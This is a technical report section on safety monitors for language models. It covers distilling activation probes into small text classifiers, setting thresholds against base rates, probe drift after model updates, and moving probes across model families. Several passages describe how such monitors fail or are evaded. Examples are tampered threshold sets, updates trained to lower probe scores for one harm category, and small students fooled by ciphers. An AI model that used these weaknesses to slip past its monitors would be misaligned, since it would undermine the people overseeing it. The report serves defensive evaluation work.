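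The result is only indirect evidence about text students, because a fine-tuned language model can memorise incorrect hard labels, while a linear probe can learn only a simple rule. Soft labels might therefore help a text student more than they help a probe, especially when the original labels contain many errors.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also distilled a text classifier into probes, using hard labels from Llama Guard 3 8B. With 600 training prompts from each of two datasets, ordinary probes reached an average AUROC of 0.965 on one and 0.886 on the other. But Llama Guard also labelled the test data, so these figures measure how well the probes reproduced its labels, including the wrong ones.

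### The nearest published cases

No published study appears to have trained a text classifier on a safety probe's scores and tested it as a guard. The closest case is a hobby project, seq2feature, which its developer describes in *Competitive AI safety is the loss function to make sure AI*. It distills a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into a 5.3-megabyte text model that predicts which of 2,048 features are active in a passage. The text model runs on an ordinary processor.

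Of the five features the student predicted with the highest confidence, an average of 95.6% were active, compared with 84% for a classifier based on word counts and 30% for always choosing the five most common features. On balanced tests of whether a particular feature was active, the student was right 90% of the time and the word-count classifier 75%.

This shows that a very small text model can recover much of what a large model's features represent, but not that the student would make a good guard. About 138 features were active in each passage, so the student could get a high score by naming five obvious ones, whereas a guard has to recognise one particular kind of content, which may be rare. The student's full list of feature strengths matched the teacher's only moderately, with a cosine similarity of 0.54.

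Its mistakes also suggest that it relied partly on surface cues. Given a phone number and a US social security number, it output features for phone calls and numerical sequences, but none for private data. The developer hadn't included any features for harm among the 2,048. It classified a Japanese sentence about a cat as Python code, although with lower confidence. On legal and medical text, its accuracy at detecting individual features fell to 75%.

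The safety vendor Alice describes a related method, in which it trained a small text model to imitate the last hidden states of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, to detect offers of sexual services. The small model needs ShieldGemma's activations during training but only text afterwards. It learns to copy hidden states instead of a probe's scores, so the result doesn't show how well training on a probe's scores would work.

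### Students that run on a CPU

The best evidence on how small a student can be comes from distilling a text-based guard. In the CPU recipe, Llama Guard 3 8B labeled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm. This took about eight hours on a GPU with 8 GB of memory. Students of several sizes then learned from these hard labels.

The table shows some of the results. Each F1 figure is the average of the scores for the seven categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The times are medians for one prompt on a six-core desktop processor.

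| Model | Weights | F1, standard prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| Word and character counts | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1 ms |

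The F1 scores make the students look closer to the teacher than they would be in use. The standard and adversarial sets contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms on harmless text don't lower these scores. The word-count classifier had the best F1 of any student on the standard set, but it flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts.

The Qwen student flagged six fewer of the 600 harmless prompts than its teacher, a difference well within the margin of error. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues present this as an advantage of distillation, but the student also caught slightly fewer harmful prompts, 70.8% compared with 73.6%, so it may have been less likely to flag any prompt. The harmless test prompts also came from some of the same collections as the training data, which favours the students.

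The Qwen model in the F1 columns ran at full precision, while the 128-millisecond figure is for a compressed version with an F1 of 0.467 on the standard prompts. Qwen was trained on prompts cut off after 128 tokens, so the results don't show how it would handle long documents.

DistilBERT looks like the best starting point for a CPU guard, but it would need a different threshold from the one used in the study. Even the lowest false positive rate in the table, 3.8%, would be far too high for ordinary traffic. Many of the harmless prompts were chosen to look dangerous, so the rate on real traffic should be lower, but the study didn't measure it.

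The study shows that small text models can learn most of a much larger model's ability to apply a safety policy. It doesn't show that a probe would have been a better teacher than Llama Guard. It also doesn't show whether distillation helped, because the team never trained a student on the original datasets' labels.

### Probes compared with word counts

A text student might fail if the probe uses something a text model can't easily learn. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes with text-only classifiers on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, while its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person.

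Tsatsos trained probes on four open-weight models and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The text-only classifiers used the same prompts and the same kind of logistic regression, but with counts of words, word pairs or short character sequences instead of activations. The best one used character sequences. The table reports AUC, another name for AUROC.

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench set | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
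|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. The OR-Bench set contains 2,474 prompts from other sources, including 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe. The margin there was 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 3% or less of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they seem to respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds.

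*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) found a larger gap on a different task, predicting when a safety classifier's verdict conflicts with its deployer's policy. A probe on the classifier's activations caught 29–81% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset. A logistic regression on short sequences from the same text caught 7–56%, always at least 21.6 percentage points less than the probe.

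#### Why a strong student could do better

These comparisons show that word counts are a poor substitute for activations. They don't show how well a strong text model would do. Consider these two requests:

- Help the police find the witness before the killer.
- Help the killer find the witness before the police.

They contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that counts single words has to give them the same score. A pretrained language model can use the word order to tell who is looking for the witness.

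Tsatsos's text-only classifiers also had to learn everything about language from fewer than 450 prompts. If "Python" didn't appear in the training prompts, the single-word classifier had no weight for it. The probes used activations from models that had billions of weights and had already learned about programming. A student fine-tuned from DistilBERT or a small Qwen model would start with some knowledge of language, and the probe could label hundreds of thousands of training examples for it.

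A text-only student could in principle match a probe, because activations add no information about the text. In practice, good text classifiers have done about as well as probes. Anthropic's classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly outperformed its linear probe, and Rakuten's DeBERTa classifier did at least as well as its probe. Both classifiers are larger than most of the CPU students, so it is unclear how much accuracy a very small student would lose.

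### What distillation loses

The student also learns the probe's systematic mistakes. If the teacher were Tsatsos's probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a perfect copy would flag the same 35% of alarming but harmless prompts. The student can average out random errors when many similar examples have different scores, but it can't correct a consistent mistake unless other labels contradict the probe.

Poor calibration on new data would make this worse. Tsatsos set the probes' thresholds to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, but the same thresholds caught only 19–34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts. A student trained on the uncorrected OR-Bench scores would learn to treat many toxic prompts as fairly safe.

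A student can copy a teacher's labeling patterns as well as its errors. Llama Guard's format allows two categories per prompt, but only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the commercially usable data had two. The Qwen student never assigned two categories to a test prompt.

Copied errors can also mislead a developer about the cause of a problem. All the models in the CPU study did badly on harmful advice, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is poorly defined. They may be right, because the advice often doesn't look harmful by itself. But every student learned the category from the same teacher, so their shared failure isn't independent evidence that the definition is at fault.

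#### Less useful second opinions

A classifier distilled from a probe is likely to be a poor complement to that probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B classifier improved their high-stakes probe's results in a cascade, even though the classifier alone was less accurate than the probe. The two seemed to pick up different information. A student trained to reproduce the probe's scores would lose much of that benefit, so a deployer that plans to keep its probe should train the second classifier on independent labels.

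#### Retraining and attacks

Adding a policy to the student takes more work than adding a probe to a sidecar, because the deployer also has to score a large body of text again, then retrain and retest the student. The deployer can train a single student with several outputs on scores for several policies, but has to know those policies in advance.

The student may be easier to fool than the probe, because a small text model may not be able to interpret a cipher or rare language that the sidecar can. If the student runs on users' devices, attackers can also copy it and test as many prompts as they like. The deployer should therefore include disguised attacks in both the training data and the test set, and use a larger student if the current one misses many attacks that the probe catches.

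### Would the original labels do as well?

The developer could instead fine-tune the text classifier directly on the labelled examples it used to train the probe. If it has many accurate labels, this is probably the better choice, because it is simpler, avoids the probe's errors and needs no white-box access. The Anthropic result on soft and hard labels also gives little reason to expect that replacing good labels with a teacher's scores on the same text would improve the classifier.

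Distillation makes more sense when the developer has few labels and plenty of unlabelled traffic, because a probe can learn from a small labelled set. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on between 32 and one million labels and found that probes on larger models reached their lowest error with fewer labels. A probe trained on 500 examples could therefore label 100,000 more to train a small student model that would learn poorly from the original 500.

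The quality of the original labels matters too. For *Protect* (2025), a guard for business applications, a teacher model rechecked the training labels and changed about 21% of them, mostly on items originally marked as violations. If the teacher was right, training directly on the old labels would have taught the guard to raise many false alarms. But the teacher may have been wrong, so people should check a sample of the changes.

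A deployer could use a strong language model instead of a probe as the teacher, and have it label the same traffic. This would cost more than using a probe, but only once. In Google's tests, the selected probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash were weak against different kinds of attack, so the better teacher may depend on what the guard has to catch.

#### The comparison that would decide it

A fair test would train the same text model in four ways and compare the results.

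| Training data | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original examples with their original labels | How well direct training works |
| Original examples with the probe's scores | Whether scores are better than labels on the same text |
| Original labelled examples plus unlabelled traffic scored by the probe | Whether the probe helps by labelling more text |
| Original labelled examples plus the same traffic labelled by a prompted language model | Whether another teacher works better |

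Each version should start from the same pretrained weights and get the same tuning effort over several random seeds. The developer would compare the share of attacks each version misses at the same low false positive rate, using human labels that no teacher influenced. The developer should repeat the test with, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 original labels, because distillation may lose its advantage as labels become plentiful.

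*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses part of this design to study agents that may leak a secret. It trains a word-count classifier on the same labelled examples as its probe, to separate the benefit of training from the benefit of activations. The text monitors that were not trained on these examples did much worse than the probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.36 in one set of tests. If the probe had been compared only with those monitors, some of the benefit of training would have been wrongly attributed to the activations. Testing whether distillation is worthwhile would require training a strong pretrained model as the text classifier instead of a word counter.

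The test data could still hide differences between the four versions. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that the labels in many public safety datasets can be predicted from the words alone, so all four versions might do equally well on them. The study instead used pairs of examples built to differ only in the request, with the same surrounding text and the same refusal. A deployer could build similar pairs from its own traffic and test on them alongside ordinary exchanges.

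The probe is worth distilling if adding traffic scored by the probe clearly reduces missed attacks, and does so more than labels from a language model do. If direct training does equally well, the deployer can leave out the probe and the sidecar.

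## Setting the threshold and revalidating after model changes

In-model probes, sidecars and distilled classifiers all score each exchange, and the deployer has to decide how high the score must be before the guard acts. Harmful exchanges are so rare in ordinary traffic that even a very low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections.

### Base rates

In this invented example, a product handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The guard catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises about 1,090 flags, of which only 90, or 8%, are right. This share is the guard's precision:

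precision = π·R / (π·R + (1 − π)·F)

Here π is the base rate (the share of traffic that is harmful), R is recall (the share of harmful exchanges the guard catches) and F is the false positive rate. The same guard would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half harmful, so precision on a balanced test set is almost useless for estimating precision on live traffic.

Now suppose a second stage checks every flag and keeps 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

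| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Both stages | 85.5 | 50 | 63% |

The 5% figure depends on the two stages making independent errors. If the second stage tends to misjudge the same harmless exchanges as the first, it might keep half of the false alarms, and precision would be only 15%. A deployer that uses a probe as a first stage, as Cunningham and colleagues did, should therefore test the second stage on the probe's own false alarms.

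### Why AUROC misleads

AUROC depends on how a guard ranks all exchanges, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% only the highest-scoring thousandth of harmless exchanges determines the threshold. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tsatsos uses this formula to measure how well a probe separates the two classes. The share of harmful exchanges the guard catches at a false positive rate F is then

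R = Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(1 − F))

| AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

In the example above, a guard with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 22 of the 100 harmful exchanges and still raise 1,000 false alarms.

Real scores only roughly follow the bell curves that the formula assumes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.917 and 0.970 for probes on Mistral 7B on two datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught 40% and 71% of harmful prompts, while the formula gives 36% and 63%.

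A deployer should report recall at the false positive rate it will use, along with the number of harmless examples used to estimate that rate. It should also report the expected number of flags per million exchanges and the precision at a plausible base rate.

### From a harmless sample to blocking

The deployer first decides how many false alarms it can handle. If its reviewers can read about 1,000 flags per million exchanges, the false positive rate can be at most 0.1%. The deployer then scores a large sample of harmless traffic and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of the sample scores at or above it.

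The sample has to be large because only the highest scores determine the threshold. With 1,000 exchanges, the threshold depends on a single score. With 100,000, it depends on the top 100, and the true false positive rate will typically be within about 10% of the target. Similar exchanges from one user add little information, so the sample should cover many users.

Live traffic also contains some attacks. At the example's base rate, a sample of 100,000 exchanges would include about ten, most of them with scores near the top. Leaving them in would make the threshold too high, so people should read the few hundred highest-scoring exchanges and remove the harmful ones.

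Next, the deployer measures recall at this threshold on labelled attacks. If recall is too low, the deployer needs a better guard or enough reviewers to handle the additional flags from a lower threshold.

The guard then runs as a shadow deployment, which lasted a month at Anthropic. The deployer compares the live flag rate with the target and has people label the flagged exchanges. If the rate is far off, the original sample probably didn't match live traffic, and the deployer can choose a new threshold from the recorded scores.

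Shadow deployment is a good way to measure false alarms but a poor way to measure missed attacks. In the example, the guard leaves nearly a million exchanges unflagged, and ten of them are harmful, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged exchanges at random has about a 1% chance of finding any harmful ones. To measure misses, the deployer has to send known attacks through the full production system from test accounts.

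After that, the deployer can let flags trigger a second check or human review. Later, it can block exchanges that the second check also flags, starting with a small share of users. It should decide in advance what refusal rate would make it switch blocking off.

### What a model update does to a probe

An in-model probe's threshold is valid only for the model version on which the deployer measured it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tests linear probes on two open models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights, after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, caused a drop that large in 43%.

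Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal data, and in 8% of tests of probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that the updates had moved the information within the activations without destroying it.

For probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The recall figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so one or two of them determined the threshold.

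Recall at a fixed false positive rate also assumes that the deployer resets the threshold after the update. Shire and Kim studied what happens when the deployer doesn't. They used 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion weights and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. In each test, they trained a linear probe on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new version.

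The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows five of the tests.

| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
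| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a product with that guard would refuse about one in seven harmless prompts. The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these two figures imply because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data. In the last row, the guard caught half as many attacks as before, and the only change users would have noticed was fewer interruptions.

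The average false positive rate can also hide a larger increase on some kinds of harmless prompts. When Phi-3 mini was updated to Phi-3.5 mini, the overall rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words.

#### Why the ranking survives and the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update adds the same amount to every score. In an invented example, harmless scores average 0 and harmful scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33.

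| Added to every score | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

The last row closely resembles the Mistral Instruct update. In practice, updates also change the spread of the scores. In 63 further comparisons, Shire and Kim could account for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases using the average and spread of the harmless scores, but in only 73% using the average alone.

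#### Which updates are risky

It's hard to predict which updates will move the threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the study's first phase, and most of those updates turned a base model into a chat model. It at least doubled in only two of the nine tests in the second phase, which mostly covered updates to existing chat models. But the two phases also used different prompt formats, which may explain some of the difference.

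Even a short fine-tune can push a probe's false positive rate well above its target. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the rate at the worst layer of Mistral 7B was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a developer who fine-tunes a model to make it safer shouldn't assume that its safety probe will still work.

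### Checking and repairing the threshold

A deployer can check for this drift without new labels by running its stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many score above the old threshold. Across the layers that Shire and Kim tested in their first phase, this check detected 93.6% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on falls in AUROC detected only 1.9%. The check also correctly cleared 88.6% of the remaining cases.

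If the false positive rate has moved, the deployer can choose a new threshold from the same scores. In the nine tests of this fix, the average rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The harmless prompts used to set the threshold have to resemble current traffic, because a threshold set on one kind of harmless text can be wrong for another.

Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the largest shift (first row of the table of updates), the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at its new threshold, down from 40% before the update. To recover the lost recall, a deployer has to retrain the probe.

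The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the new 1% threshold was higher than the score of every harmless prompt. The guard then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Another repair, called realignment, leaves the probe unchanged and uses a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. The developer fits the map by running the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports that realignment repaired all 111 degraded probes it was tried on, judged by AUROC. Shire and Kim found that it often leaves the threshold wrong. The false positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 with another. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore still measure the false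 positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

A deployer can't tell from harmless prompts whether an update has made the probe miss one kind of attack. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the probe's scores for a single category of harm. In one of the three categories tested, three of five updates passed both the AUROC rule and a check on harmless scores. Testing the probe on a separate set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected all three. The researchers designed that test after seeing the results for these updates. An attacker who knew the prompts might evade it, so a deployer should keep its own set secret.

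### From base models to distilled ones

Reasoning models are often made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning a base model on text from a stronger reasoning model. In October 2026, Tsatsos tested whether probes still work after this change. He applied each of the four base-model probes he had compared with word counts, unchanged, to two other versions of its model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the other the developer's own chat version.

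Ranking accuracy again changed little. On XSTest, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 38–68% of alarming but harmless prompts on the distilled models, up from 29–42% on the base models.

AUROC on those prompts changed little, so the probes probably also caught more toxic prompts. The default threshold was not set for a particular false positive rate, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of how a carefully tuned guard would behave.

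Tsatsos also measured how far each update rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The angles ranged from 17° to 35° but didn't predict the change in AUROC. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so even large shifts in other directions don't affect it. Developers therefore still need to test the probe after an update, even if they have compared the activations.

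Probes trained directly on the new models did modestly better than the transferred ones, with AUROCs 0.006 to 0.033 higher. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* also found that, for any number of labels, probes detecting true statements made fewer errors when trained on later versions of OLMo 3 than on the base model. A deployer that still has its labelled data should therefore usually retrain after a major update, even if the old probe seems to work.

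### Moving a probe to another model family

An ordinary probe trained on one model can't be used on an unrelated model, because the two models' activations differ in length and arrangement. Bakker and Louizos address this with relative representations, which describe an activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors.

They join the activations from all layers of a model into one vector g(x) for a text x. With k anchors a_1 to a_k, the relative representation is a list of k angles:

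R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a_1)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Suppose one model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new text as (1, 1). The text is at 45° to both anchors. A second model might represent the anchors as (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) and the text as (0, 1, 1). The anchor vectors are longer and the coordinates are different, but both angles are still 45°. A probe trained on the first model's angles would give the text the same score on the second model.

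Real models match only approximately. Bakker and Louizos trained relative probes with 600 anchors on six open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, again using labels from Llama Guard. They applied each probe to models it hadn't been trained on. For each new model, they chose the source probe that had transferred best among the other models. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Probe and model | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
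|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Relative probe, same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Relative probe, moved within the six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Moved to OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Moved to Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Moved to GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

When moved between the six models, the probes kept about 85% of their advantage over guessing. Results on three newer models from other families were mixed. On OLMo, the probes did slightly better than the six-model average on Toxic-chat and worse on BeaverTails. On Gemma and GPT-OSS, they did much worse on both. The BeaverTails figures for all three newer models are unreliable because only 1.0–4.8% of the models' answers were unsafe.

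Recall fell more than AUROC when the probes were transferred to a new model, even at a false positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for most products. A transferred relative probe is therefore better for finding training examples on the new model than for blocking its answers.

Relative probes look more promising for updates to a single model. On two Qwen models, they lost less AUROC than ordinary probes after quantization and fine-tuning. But AUROC doesn't measure whether the threshold still works, so the deployer would have to test that separately.

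Moving a relative probe to a new model requires that model's activations, both for the anchors and for every exchange the guard checks, but no labels from it. The method therefore can't be used on a closed model. It could help a company that serves many open models or wants to replace an old sidecar.

### What an update means for each placement

Any update to the served model can affect an in-model probe by changing the activations, the replies or both. A deployer can keep a sidecar's activations stable by pinning its weights, numerical precision and chat format, so that the same text gets nearly the same score every time. A distilled classifier is stable in the same way.

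If the provider of a closed model releases a new version, the guard has to judge replies that may differ from its training data in style, length or format. Longer replies are a particular problem for a guard that uses the highest token score as its result. A guard that scores only users' messages is less affected, unless users start asking for different things.

| Placement | What a new served model changes | How to detect the effect |
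|---|---|---|
| In-model probe | Activations and replies | Run stored prompts through the new model and score the activations |
| Pinned sidecar | Replies | Send stored prompts to the new model and score its new replies |
| Distilled classifier | Replies | Send stored prompts to the new model and score its new replies |

Rescoring old exchanges with a sidecar or distilled classifier would reveal nothing, because neither the guard nor the text has changed.

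The provider of a closed model may also change it without telling customers. A deployer can request a fixed version if the API offers one, and track the share of exchanges the guard flags each day. If a guard normally raises 1,000 flags a day, chance alone would move the count by about 30. Real traffic varies more, so the deployer should base its alarm limits on the variation seen during shadow deployment. A sudden fall deserves as much attention as a rise, because it may mean that the guard has stopped catching attacks.

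### Revalidation checklist

A deployer should follow these steps after any change to the served model, the sidecar, the chat format or the serving software. If the model is closed and may change without notice, the deployer should also follow them on a regular schedule.

1. Record the old and new versions of every component, including the probe, its layer and its threshold.
2. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new system, generating new replies if the guard scores replies, and measure the false positive rate at the old threshold.
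3. Measure the rate separately on harmless prompts that sound dangerous and on important groups of users.
4. Measure recall at the old threshold on secret, labelled attacks, separately for each category of harm.
5. If the false positive rate has moved, reset the threshold on harmless examples that match current traffic and that no outsider can alter.
6. Measure recall again at the new threshold, and retrain the guard if it is too low.
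7. Test the second stage on the first stage's new false alarms.
8. Send known attacks through the complete production system, including streaming and caching.
9. Run the revised guard as a shadow deployment and have people label its flags before it blocks anything. Keep the previous model and guard in service until then if possible.
10. Set new upper and lower alarm limits for the daily flag rate.
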